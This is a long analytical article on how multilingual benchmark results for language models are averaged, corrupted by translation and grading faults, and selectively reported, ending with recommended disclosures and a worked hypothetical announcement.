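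The seven models are open and have between 3.5 and 122 billion parameters. The strongest commercial models probably have smaller gaps in percentage points on these benchmarks, if only because they score close to 100% in many languages.

### Do better models have smaller gaps?

A developer might argue that a rising average is enough, because weak languages will catch up as models improve. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, examined this with published results for 13 models and model variants on 11 multilingual datasets. They first estimated the score that a typical model would get on each task in each language. They then calculated a ratio for every result:

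performance realisation ratio = model's score / expected score for that language and task

If a typical model scores 60% on a task in Swahili, a model that scores 66% has a ratio of 66/60, or 1.10. The average of a model's ratios measures its overall performance. Its disparity is the standard deviation of those ratios divided by that average.

Hu and colleagues found that higher overall performance didn't always mean lower disparity between languages. GPT-4 had a higher average ratio than two older models, mT5-Base and mBERT, but its ratios were also more uneven. The comparison is imperfect because developers had trained the older models specifically for the tasks, whereas GPT-4 worked from instructions and a few examples. Among OpenAI's models, the newer ones performed better and more evenly. The results come from a benchmark published in 2023, so they are weak evidence about the gaps in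 current models.

A model can have zero disparity on this measure and still score much lower in one language than in another. Suppose typical models score 90% in English and 50% in Swahili, and one model gets exactly those scores. Its ratio to the typical score is 1.0 in both languages, so its disparity is zero despite a gap of 40 points. Hu and colleagues chose this definition because equal scores are often out of reach, so they consider a model fair if every language reaches the level that current resources allow. The measure is useful for comparing developers, but a Swahili speaker can't learn from it how well the model works in Swahili.

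The study also shows that an average can overstate how well models handle a language. Haitian Creole appeared in only one of the 11 datasets, XCOPA, on which models do well in most languages. Its unadjusted average put it among the ten best-served languages, but it fell to 34th after Hu and colleagues allowed for how easy XCOPA is.

Many multilingual benchmarks publish only each model's average over languages, and nobody can recover the individual scores from that. These benchmarks therefore don't provide enough data for a more detailed statistical model, in which a task could be harder in some languages than in others.

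### When the average isn't the problem

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how well 11 commercial models translate Chinese text in images, such as product photos, into seven languages. Their paper, *Rethinking Multilingual Vision-Language Translation*, has a section titled "The Masking Effect of Averaging". They report scores for three groups of languages, which they call high-, medium- and low-resource. The last column here is calculated from the other three.

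| Model | High: English | Medium: German, Spanish, Japanese | Low: Arabic, Russian, Hindi | Mean of seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 57.8 | 50.2 | 45.7 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.3 | 56.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Average of all 11 models | 58.4 | 52.4 | 51.2 | 52.7 |

Wang and colleagues warn that strong results in high-resource languages can hide weak ones elsewhere, but their own figures show only a mild version of this. Most of the difference is between English and the other six languages, and English has little influence on the mean because it is only one language of the seven. The mean is just 1.5 points above the average for the low group, so it would not badly mislead a reader the way the English score alone would.

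Claude 3.7 was slightly better than GPT-4o in the first two groups and 3.6 points worse in the third, which the 1.1-point difference between their means conceals.

The labels are a bigger problem, because they class Russian, Arabic and Hindi as low-resource, which they are not by most standards. Russian is one of the most common languages on the web, and other researchers count Arabic and Hindi as high-resource. This may be why two DeepSeek models did better in the "low" group than in the medium one, and why GPT-4o did about equally well in both. A developer that used the same labels could claim good results in low-resource languages without testing any language that has little data.

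### Which languages enter the average?

An untested language can't lower an average. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks, which draw on 242 datasets and cover 219 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the details from the benchmarks' papers, and the researchers checked them by hand.

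Many of the 219 languages have been tested very little. The paper says that 36% of them appear in only one dataset, although it also gives the number as 48, which would be 22%. The results for those languages can't be checked against a second dataset.

Tests also cover a much narrower range of tasks in languages with few resources. The researchers sorted tasks into 15 categories, such as translation, coding and safety. The ten languages in the top tier had tests in a median of 14 categories, but the 160 languages in tiers 0 to 2 typically had tests in only one to three. For tier 0, more than half of the testing was translation or classification (sorting texts by sentiment, for instance), while coding, safety and following instructions each made up about 1%.

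A developer that wants to report reasoning or coding skill in many languages will find no test for most of them. Few developers could fix this alone, since a good new test needs fluent speakers and often subject experts. Leaving out a language that has no test is misleading when the developer describes the average as "multilingual performance" without saying which languages it covers, but the omission isn't selective presentation in itself.

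The scores in *DEPART* suggest how much the choice of languages can affect an average. The seven models average 54.5% when each of the five tiers contributes the same number of languages, but 65.0% when only the top two tiers are included. This 10.5-point difference is far larger than most of the differences that developers advertise between models, though the exact figure is uncertain because the tests were partly different for each tier.

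Two developers' averages are comparable only if they cover the same languages. In the example with ten languages, a developer that left out the two weak ones would report a rise from 90% to 93%, while a rival that had the same results but averaged all ten would report a rise from 82.0% to 83.2%.

### What do developers report?

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues also read the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. Of these releases, 35% reported no multilingual benchmark. Documentation for 11 of the 15 open models listed the languages tested, compared with one of the eight closed models. A release could be counted as listing its languages without giving a score for each one, so the share that published scores for every language may be even lower.

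The releases also shared few multilingual tests. The three most popular, INCLUDE (regional knowledge), FLORES-200 (translation) and MGSM (mathematics), each appeared in only four of the 23 releases. Readers can therefore seldom use multilingual averages to compare models from different developers.

OpenAI once published more detail about particular languages. Its 2024 system card for GPT-4o has a section on underrepresented languages. Outside researchers helped build the tests for that section in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, and OpenAI reported that the model had narrowed the gap between these languages and English. The first nine chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which cover subjects such as jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment, have no section on languages, though some of their tests may include prompts in languages other than English.

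Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists multilingual tests among the areas it covers, and its summary calls the model "substantially stronger than Claude Opus 4.8 across the board". A higher average on multilingual tests wouldn't establish that for every language, as the ten-language example shows. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of its newest models, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, has sections on coding, cybersecurity and science but none on languages.

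People also tend to quote averages. In the Hacker News thread *System Card*, a reader summarised the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with one figure for each of three multilingual benchmarks: 93.2% on Global MMLU, a general-knowledge test; 92.9% on MILU, a test in Indian languages and English; and 90.5% on INCLUDE.

These are high scores, but an average over many languages leaves room for a very low one. MILU has 11 languages. If a model scored 95% in ten of them and averaged 92.9%, its score in the last would be:

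11 × 92.9 − 10 × 95 = 71.9%

Global MMLU is available in 42 languages. If a model scored 95% in 41 of them and averaged 93.2% over all 42, its score in the last would be:

42 × 93.2 − 41 × 95 = 19.4%

An average of 93.2% over 42 languages can't rule out that a model does worse in one of them than it would by guessing on a test with four options. There is no reason to think that Anthropic's models do that badly in any of these languages. An average of 92.9% over 11 languages guarantees a somewhat higher minimum score.

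### Safety in the weakest language

Most people write in a language they already speak, but someone who wants to misuse a model can use translation software to pick whichever language works best. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests in nine languages and 20% in a tenth. Its macro-average is 2.9%, but the rate that matters for a determined attacker is 20%. If 1% of speakers use the tenth language, a speaker-weighted mean would be even more misleading, at about 1.2%.

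Few results from multilingual safety tests have been published. Only four of the 23 releases that Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues examined reported any: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Cohere's Tiny Aya and Command A. In the 242 datasets, safety tests were rare, and almost all were in languages with more resources.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a joint test that government institutes ran in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. (The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.) Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise. The institutes translated questions from three existing benchmarks into about 6,000 new prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual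 property and resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

A language model graded the answers first, and its grades looked fairly similar across languages, apart from some outliers in categories such as privacy. Experts in each language then reviewed the answers and disagreed with the automated grader in several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi. A single safety score for all ten languages would have concealed this disagreement, as well as differences between kinds of risk. According to a later summary by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest area, particularly outside English.

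The exercise covered only two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which are now old. The institutes based their results on one run per language, after trial runs in English, Japanese and Chinese had given consistent totals. Some languages had few reviewers. The exercise is therefore better evidence about how to test than about the safety of current models.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) says that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, and that public tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks are concentrated in English. It recommends reporting results by language, by type of harm and, where relevant, by dialect or script, rather than as one aggregate score. It also recommends reporting how much the people who graded the answers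 disagreed.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that nobody can test thousands of languages in full. It suggests full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for a second group, and a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. It also suggests that jailbreak resistance tests cover more languages than other tests, because attackers can use languages that few ordinary users write in. Its brief is only advice and doesn't report how many members follow it, but it means that the developers' own industry body considers a single multilingual safety score inadequate for the most serious risks.

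### Why publish an average at all?

Few readers would study a table with 42 languages, several benchmarks and half a dozen rival models. The macro-average is a reasonable summary for someone who only wants to know whether a new model is generally better outside English.

An average is also less noisy than the scores it combines. By Miller's figures for MGSM, the standard error is about 2.7 points for a score in one language and 1.62 points for the average over all ten. A 3-point gain in the average is therefore better evidence of improvement than a 3-point gain in any single language.

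Full tables of per-language scores can also be presented selectively. If two models are equally good in 42 languages, and a developer tests each difference at the usual 5% level, about two of the differences will look significant by chance. The developer can then announce that its model leads in those two languages. Reporting an average over languages chosen in advance prevents this.

An average also makes it possible to compare models when none is best in every language. If one model is better in Hindi and another in Korean, a buyer who needs both has to combine the scores. Equal weights are simple and hard to manipulate, but choosing them is still a judgment about fairness, because they give a language with a million speakers the same importance as one with 500 million.

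Publishing safety scores for each language could help attackers choose the one in which a model's safeguards are weakest. A developer could reasonably withhold the names of the weakest languages until it has fixed the problem, and share the full results with government institutes in the meantime. It could still publish the worst score without naming the language, so this risk does not justify publishing only the average.

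## Do multilingual tests create gaps between languages, or hide them?

Reporting a separate score for each language avoids the problems of an average, but the scores can still be wrong. A bad translation, or a grading program that misreads foreign numbers, can make a good model look weak. A test can also hide a model's weaknesses, for example by asking mostly about the United States or by leaving out the hardest languages.

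### A French gap that came mostly from the test

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google, 2025) tested 11 models on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school maths problems in English and their translations into ten other languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili but only 80.0% in French, even though Swahili has far less digital text than French. All 11 models did worse in French than in English, by 5.6 to 17.6 points.

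One cause was the grading program, which the team had taken from the benchmark website Kaggle. The program deleted commas and treated every full stop as a decimal point. It therefore read "2.000" (two thousand) as 2, and the price "18,00" (eighteen) as 1800.

The other cause was errors in the questions, although professional translators had produced them. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the Girl Scouts, while the German version asks how many are. Some of the English originals were also ambiguous, and one was wrong. Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the grading separately, which shows how much each contributed to GPT-5's gap:

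| Version of the test | English | French | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | 80.0% | 17.6 |
| New grading only | 97.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 |
| Corrected questions only | 99.6% | 88.0% | 11.6 |
| Both | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 |

The new grading added 10 points in French and the corrected questions another 8.4. The remaining gap of 1.2 points is three questions.

Some of the 10 points may have nothing to do with French numbers. The old program gave no credit if a response left out the required word for "answer", whereas the new one takes the last number in the response. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, a later maths benchmark, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) counted unreadable answers as wrong because they consider following the format part of the task. Both rules are defensible, but under the stricter one a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model is bad at maths in that language.

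A separate experiment supports the Google team's account. In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain their reasoning in English, which should have largely avoided the problem with number formats. GPT-5 scored 89.9% on 248 of the original French questions, almost the same as the 90.0% that Peter and colleagues got by changing only the grading.

The grading fault had an even larger effect in Bengali. Google's Gemma 3 27B often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the program didn't convert, and scored 45.2%. Its score rose to 86.4% with the new grading and to 91.2% with the corrected questions as well. The smaller Gemma 3 12B was far ahead on the original test, with 74.0%, but fell behind after both corrections, with 85.6%.

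### Where a gap remained

The strongest models scored almost the same in all 11 languages. The gap between the highest and lowest language scores was 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the three scored highest in English.

Some smaller models still had large gaps after the corrections. GPT OSS 20B scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English, a gap of 18.4 points, compared with 22.0 on the original test. Gemma 3 12B's gap between the same two languages fell only from 13.2 to 12.0 points.

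Peter and colleagues warn that the result for the strongest models doesn't mean that gaps have disappeared everywhere. MGSM is now so easy for these models that it leaves little room for a difference to show. It also leaves out most of the world's languages. Xu and colleagues included four African languages that aren't in MGSM, and found much larger gaps:

| Model | English | Amharic | Igbo | Yoruba | Twi |
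|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 87.5% | 89.9% | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 71.8% | 79.8% | 74.6% | 46.8% |

Some of the Twi questions may be mistranslated too, but that can't explain most of GPT-5's gap. Gemini 3 Pro solved 77.8% of the Twi questions, so at most about 22% were unsolvable. GPT-5 failed 53.2%, so at least 31% of the Twi questions were ones that GPT-5 failed and Gemini 3 Pro solved.

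The familiar wording of the problems may hide part of the gap between languages. When Xu and colleagues changed the numbers in the problems, GPT-5's score fell 4.0 points in English and 9.6 in Igbo, so the gap grew from 17.0 to 22.6 points. Changing the names made much less difference.

### Did the repair remove real difficulty?

Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most of the strong models failed in a given language, rather than having speakers of each language check every question. Gemini 2.5 Pro then translated these questions again and checked that the new versions kept all the relevant facts. If the models still couldn't solve a question, the team repeated the process or reworded the English original.

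This method misses errors that don't stop models from finding the answer. One German question had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday". This made the problem invalid, but most models inferred the intended meaning and solved it. The team found this error only by reading the questions.

A more serious objection is that the method itself could have closed the gap. Suppose models fail a correctly translated question because it uses an unusual Telugu word. Gemini translates it again with a more common word, and the models now pass. The test no longer measures a real weakness in the models' Telugu. The strong models scored nearly 100% partly because the team kept revising the questions these models failed.

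Many of the changes also did more than correct mistranslations. According to *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), which uses the corrected benchmark, the revision changed an average of 15.8% of the questions in each language, or about 40. When Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the changes by type, the most common was an improvement in clarity or precision, which makes questions fairer but may also make them easier. The second most common was the correction of wrong values.

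The main finding holds despite this objection. More than half of GPT-5's improvement in French came from the grading, which doesn't depend on how the team chose questions to revise. Anyone who reads both versions can see the German errors. GPT OSS 20B still lagged in Swahili, though it should have caught up if the revision had simply made everything easy. The size of the remaining gaps is less certain, and the estimates for the strongest models may be too low.

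Enevoldsen and colleagues took more care with translation. Native speakers used language models to help translate 100 problem templates into 14 languages, and adapted the currencies and units. The researchers then generated 20 versions of each problem in all 15 languages, including English. They also reviewed the templates that Claude Opus 4.8 failed, but left correcting the translations to native speakers.

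Open models still did better in languages with more text on the web. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount of text (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. The researchers estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters performs about as well in Marathi as a model with 10 billion does in English. The gap between languages was smaller for larger models and for those that reasoned before answering, which fits the Google result.

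Corrections can spread slowly. *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026), published almost a year after the Google study, calls MGSM a standard measure of multilingual arithmetic and cites the 2022 original.

### How much do translation errors matter elsewhere?

Many multilingual benchmarks rely on machine translation. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied three English benchmarks that the translation service DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. In one question, DeepL translated the answer "Wrong", a moral judgment, into French as "Faux", which means factually false.

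Models were 6 to 8 points less likely to answer correctly when a translation contained an error, after allowing for whether they had solved the English version. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63% of the translated cases, and its estimate of the effect was 6.76 points:

overall loss ≈ 0.63 × 6.76 ≈ 4.3 points

This is a correlation, so some of the loss may have other causes, such as sentences that are hard both to translate and to understand. The loss was similar for all eight models, and their estimated ranking without the translation errors was almost identical. A machine-translated benchmark can therefore be adequate for comparing two models in Danish but misleading for comparing one model's scores in Danish and English.

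Better translation software should reduce the problem. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) points out that leading language models already translate better than the tools that produced some widely used multilingual benchmarks.

### When translated questions hide a gap

Even a perfect translation of a question about America still tests knowledge of America. For *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh, Romanou and colleagues had people review 2,850 questions from MMLU, which many developers translate for multilingual testing. The reviewers judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. (Shivalika Singh also led the Chatbot Arena study.)

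A model could answer such questions equally well in English and Swahili and still know little about Kenyan law or history. The table would show no gap, although Swahili speakers would get worse answers to the questions they are most likely to ask.

Cultural content also affected how models ranked. The researchers ranked 14 models on all the reviewed questions, then separately on the culturally specific questions and on the rest. Compared with the full ranking, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank on the culturally specific questions and 3.4 on the others.

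Culture may not be the only reason for this difference. The culturally neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is almost certain to resemble the overall ranking. The culturally specific set is smaller, at 792 questions, so its ranking is noisier. It also leans more towards the humanities, which account for 56% of its questions but 10% of the neutral ones. A model that is good at history could move up for that reason alone.

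Machine translation can hide a gap too. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on machine-translated Yoruba questions than on human-translated ones, whereas models generally did better on human translations in French. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned low-resource languages mainly from machine-translated text, so machine-translated questions resembled their training data more closely. If that is right, machine translation can inflate scores in the languages where models are weakest. The evidence comes only from 2024 models answering culturally specific questions in three languages, and mistakes in the human translations could also have contributed to the differences.

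### Translating there and back

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue that popular multilingual benchmarks mostly measure something other than language skill. They compared three open models, each in a version that reasons at length and one that doesn't. Scores on MT-AIME24, a translated mathematics competition, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with scores on a similar competition in English. Scores on INCLUDE, the test of regional knowledge, had a correlation of 0.83 with scores on an English knowledge test.

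Neither MT-AIME24 nor INCLUDE matched the preferences of people who used the models in other languages. Their correlations with user ratings on Chatbot Arena were −0.09 and −0.26, respectively. Reasoning at length raised the benchmark scores considerably but often did not improve the user ratings.

The researchers also read one model's wrong answers in 11 languages. On MT-AIME24, most came from mathematical mistakes rather than from misunderstanding the question. On INCLUDE, most were factual errors.

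Their alternative is a benchmark called Lost in Translation. A model translates an English passage through four languages in turn and back into English. One route goes through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. A second model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the final English text with the original. It starts from 100 points and deducts 1 for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 25 for each critical one. A passage passes if it keeps at least 80 points. The benchmark has 200 passages and eight routes.

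The table gives the pass rates for five of the 22 model versions. The researchers class a route as low-resource if it includes languages with very little data, even if its other languages have plenty.

| Model | High-resource routes | Medium-resource routes | Low-resource routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 94.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B (without long reasoning) | 89.0% | 81.3% | 32.0% |
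| GLM-5 (with long reasoning) | 89.8% | 80.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (with long reasoning) | 80.0% | 61.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (without long reasoning) | 81.3% | 57.7% | 1.0% |

Even these group averages hide large differences. Gemma's 32.0% is the average of 60.0% on the African route and 4.0% on the South American one, which includes Quechua and Guarani.

The size of the fall depends partly on the test's design. Each passage goes through five translations, and a serious mistake in any of them can make it fail. If every step were equally likely to succeed, independently of the others, Gemma's 89.0% on high-resource routes and 32.0% on low-resource routes would mean success rates of about 98% and 80% per step. That gap is still large, but much smaller than the original one. The size of the fall also depends on the pass mark. When Grok rated quality from 0 to 100 instead, Gemini 3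 Flash averaged 79.4 on low-resource routes and the next-best model averaged 64.4.

A route's score also doesn't show which language the model failed in, as Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge. A model might write good Swahili and Arabic and then lose the meaning in Hausa.

Round-trip translation can also miss bad writing. A stiff, word-for-word Swahili sentence might seem strange to a Swahili speaker but still pass because it is easy to turn back into the original English. The researchers tested idioms, ambiguous words and other difficult cases separately, and the models ranked much as they had on the main benchmark. But that test also used round trips, so it could miss the same problems. The researchers found that stronger models often carried awkward phrasing through to the end instead of correcting it. This helps expose some errors, but a faithful final text doesn't guarantee that the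 translations along the way were natural.

The strongest evidence for the benchmark is its correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's ratings. With six model versions, that means the two rankings differed only in the order of one adjacent pair. Six versions are also too few to show that the other benchmarks are unrelated to user preferences, and the researchers present the correlations only as an indication of direction.

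The comparison also used simple round trips through one language at a time (Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian or Spanish). So it doesn't show whether the low-resource scores match what speakers of Hausa or Quechua would prefer.

The criticism of existing benchmarks is convincing if a developer uses them as evidence of fluency. It is weaker if the developer claims that a model can solve maths problems in Thai, because MT-AIME24 tests that directly. INCLUDE can also show that a model lacks the regional knowledge its users need, even when its grammar is perfect.

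### Can an automated grader judge every language?

One clear advantage of round-trip translation is that the grader compares two English texts and doesn't need to know Amharic. When models write open-ended answers in other languages, the grader has to read those languages.

*Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from Cohere and Google, compared four language-model judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena in 18 languages other than English. Agreement averaged between 0.20 and 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no judge was best in every language. Even an excellent judge couldn't have reached 1, because people often have no clear preference, and between 27% and 43% of the votes in each language were ties. But a judge that is less accurate in one language than in another can create a gap between their scores or hide one.

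The study covered only languages with more than 200 available prompts, so it offers little reassurance about languages with less data.

Automated checks of translation quality have the same weakness. Thellmann and colleagues compared the errors that GPT-5.2 marked with those marked by professional translators in nine languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.55 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages. The three other language models tested averaged 0.23 or less. Each language had only one translator, so some of the disagreement may reflect that person's judgment.

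### How many questions does each language need?

Dividing a benchmark by language leaves fewer questions behind each score. For a model that gets 90% of MGSM's 250 questions right in one language, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 250) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

The model's accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be from 86.3% to 93.7%. Reducing the margin of error to 1 percentage point would take about 3,460 questions.

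Most multilingual tests of written answers are far smaller than that. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the majority had fewer than 500 prompts per language, and that significance tests were not yet standard in language model development. They compared two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages. A few prompts were enough to show a clear difference between the models in Hebrew, but 300 were too few in Chinese.

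Comparing a model's scores in two languages requires its results on individual questions, because the same two scores can come from different patterns of answers. Suppose a model scores 90% in one language and 86% in another on the same 250 questions, a difference of ten questions. If it solved 12 questions only in the first language and two only in the second, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.9 points, so the 4-point gap is statistically significant. If it solved 20 only in the first and 10 only in the second, the margin is about 4.3 points and the gap could be due to chance.

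Kreutzer and colleagues also recommend a stricter significance threshold when evaluators make many comparisons, since some differences will look significant by chance. With ten languages, the usual correction lowers the threshold for each comparison from 5% to 0.5%.

A statistically significant gap can still come from faults in the test. GPT-5's original 17.6-point gap in French was far too large to be due to chance, but nearly all of it came from such faults.

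### Telling a real gap from a fault in the test

The easiest check is to read a sample of the answers the grader marked wrong. Anyone who did this for GPT-5 in French or Gemma in Bengali would have found correct numbers in an unexpected format. For open-ended answers, the person checking has to know the language.

Comparing models can help separate bad questions from weak models. If every strong model fails a question in French but solves it in English, the most likely cause is the translation. If one model solves a question and another doesn't, the question is probably sound. On the original Swahili questions, GPT-5 scored 95.2% and GPT OSS 20B scored 75.6%, so on at least 19.6% of the questions GPT-5 was right and the smaller model was wrong. This is close to the 18.4-point gap that remained after the corrections.

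Comparing models on the same questions only works after the grading is fixed. Without that fix, GPT-5's score of 94.4% would have suggested that Gemma couldn't do maths in Bengali. A model may also pass a faulty question by guessing its intended meaning or remembering the answer.

Native speakers should also check a random sample of questions, including ones that models answered correctly. They can find errors like the mistaken "Thursday" and are less likely to rewrite a question just because it is hard.

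When a model scores close to 100% in every language, as GPT-5 does on the corrected MGSM, evaluators need harder questions to find out whether it is equally capable in all of them. They can also add questions that native speakers wrote about their own region, and ask for longer answers that native speakers then judge. If the model does worse in one language on these, the original test was too easy to show the gap.

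## What must a report disclose for a reader to judge its choices?

Readers can correct for selective presentation only if they know what the developer left out. For each of the three practices, a few extra facts are enough to work out how much the developer's choices could have changed the result, so readers don't need every answer the model gave.

| Practice | What to disclose | Why readers need it |
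|---|---|---|
| Choosing benchmarks | Every test run, with its result | The best five of 20 look the same as the only five |
| | The date the developer fixed the list | A list written later can leave out the bad results |
| | The claim each test supports | The developer can relabel a coding test "reasoning" |
| Handling unstable results | Runs per item and the rule for merging them | A majority vote can pass for a single attempt |
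| | The spread between runs | A lucky run looks like a typical one |
| | Every excluded item, with the reason | Broken tests look the same as inconsistent answers |
| | The score with exclusions counted as failures | The published score has no lower limit |
| Averaging languages | The score in each language | A rising average can hide a fall |
| | The number of items per language | A real fall looks the same as noise |
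| | The weight of each language | Readers can't adapt the average to their own users |

The developer has to fix the list of tests before seeing any results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this kind of commitment, called preregistration. In its version, evaluators review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before starting work with the model. The list should also cover model versions and settings, because a developer can select among those too.

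On a safety test, a failure is a harmful answer, so counting exclusions as failures means assuming that the model complied with every excluded request. This gives a worst case rather than an estimate. Exclusion can't change a score by more than the share of items excluded, so readers can work out the possible range from the number of exclusions. The reasons for the exclusions help them judge which part of that range is plausible.

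Because every run uses the same questions, the spread between runs doesn't include the sampling error from the choice of questions, and readers still have to allow for it.

### An invented announcement

Suppose a developer publishes this announcement, in which every number is accurate:

> Heron 2 is our best reasoning model yet. It beats its closest rival by an average of 4 points on five leading benchmarks. In safety testing it refused 98% of harmful requests, not counting prompts with unstable results. Its average score across 20 languages rose from 81% to 83%.

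Readers can conclude that Heron 2 beat one rival on five tests, refused nearly all the requests in part of a safety test, and gained more across languages than it lost. But Heron 2 could still be worse than that rival on most benchmarks, comply with many harmful requests, and have declined in several languages.

Now suppose the developer adds the disclosures in the table. Its list, dated before the tests, has 20 benchmarks. On the 15 that the announcement doesn't mention, Heron 2 trails its rival by an average of 1 point:

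average lead = (5 × 4 − 15 × 1) / 20 = 0.25 points

If chance gives each lead a standard deviation of 2.83 points, as in the earlier example with 20 benchmarks, this average has a standard error of 2.83 / √20, or about 0.63 points, so the two models are about level. If the list had contained only the five benchmarks, the standard error would have been about 1.27 points, and a 4-point lead would have been good evidence that Heron 2 was better on them.

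The list also includes the claim each test supports. Four of the five benchmarks in the announcement support a claim about "competition mathematics", which is much narrower than "reasoning".

The safety test had 800 requests, and the model answered each one five times. The developer excluded 100 of them. Reviewers had found that 40 were harmless, and on the other 60 the model refused in some runs and complied in others, refusing 55% of the time overall. Of the remaining 700, it refused 686 every time and complied with 14 every time. The same data give several refusal rates:

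| Method | Calculation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 exclusions left out (published) | 686 / 700 | 98.0% |
| All 100 exclusions counted as failures | 686 / 800 | 85.8% |
| Only harmless requests left out, average of the runs | (686 + 0.55 × 60) / 760 | 94.6% |
| Only harmless requests left out, refusal in all five runs | 686 / 760 | 90.3% |

The 85.8% figure is too low because it counts 40 harmless requests as failures. The best estimate for a single attempt is 94.6%, so the model complies with 5.4% of harmful requests, more than twice the 2% the announcement implies. Someone who tried each request five times would have succeeded at least once on 9.7% of them.

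In the language table, scores rose by 3 points in 18 languages and fell from 60% to 53% in Amharic and Khmer. With 200 questions per language, the margin of error for each fall is about 10 points if the noise in the two scores is independent, so either fall could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 4 points, and a 7-point fall would be good evidence of a real decline.

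The developer weighted every language equally, but a company that wants to buy the model can weight each language by the share of its users who write in it. By the same calculation as in the earlier ten-language example, the new model is worse for the company's users on average if more than 30% of them write in Amharic or Khmer.

An announcement that took all this into account would be no longer than the original:

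> Heron 2 scores about the same as its closest rival across 20 benchmarks, and may be ahead in competition mathematics. It complies with about 5% of harmful requests when each is tried once. Its scores rose in 18 of 20 languages, but may have fallen in Amharic and Khmer.

These disclosures wouldn't reveal every possible problem with the scores. The model could have memorised some answers, and the Khmer questions could be badly translated.

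### Official guidance and codes

The US standards institute NIST covers reporting in AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance released on 30 January 2026 and opened to comments until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes and discusses its reporting practices. Under the draft, evaluators should qualify their claims and "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft also covers statistical uncertainty and describes publishing transcripts as an emerging practice.

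Item-level results would let readers recalculate a score with the excluded items restored, but asking evaluators to "consider" releasing them leaves the decision to the evaluators. The Princeton researchers, who also ran the study of agent reliability, asked NIST to add how much results vary between runs on each task. They also want evaluators to stop presenting a single run as proof that a model can do something reliably.

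NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations signed, recommends reporting results by protected group, such as race or disability, when AI systems are used in areas like housing and employment. Like a per-language table, this breakdown shows differences that an average can hide.

NIST doesn't appear to have finished the guidance. The International Network's July 2026 document still links to the draft, and at the start of December the responsible NIST centre's news page listed no final version. The centre has a new name, but its role in this area is still to support voluntary standards and make voluntary testing agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

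The July document goes further than the NIST draft on selection. Besides preregistration, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and saving the rest for the final score. But it wrote the document for third-party evaluators, not for developers announcing their own models. It also tells evaluators to keep full logs, which isn't the same as publishing them, and it can't enforce any of this.

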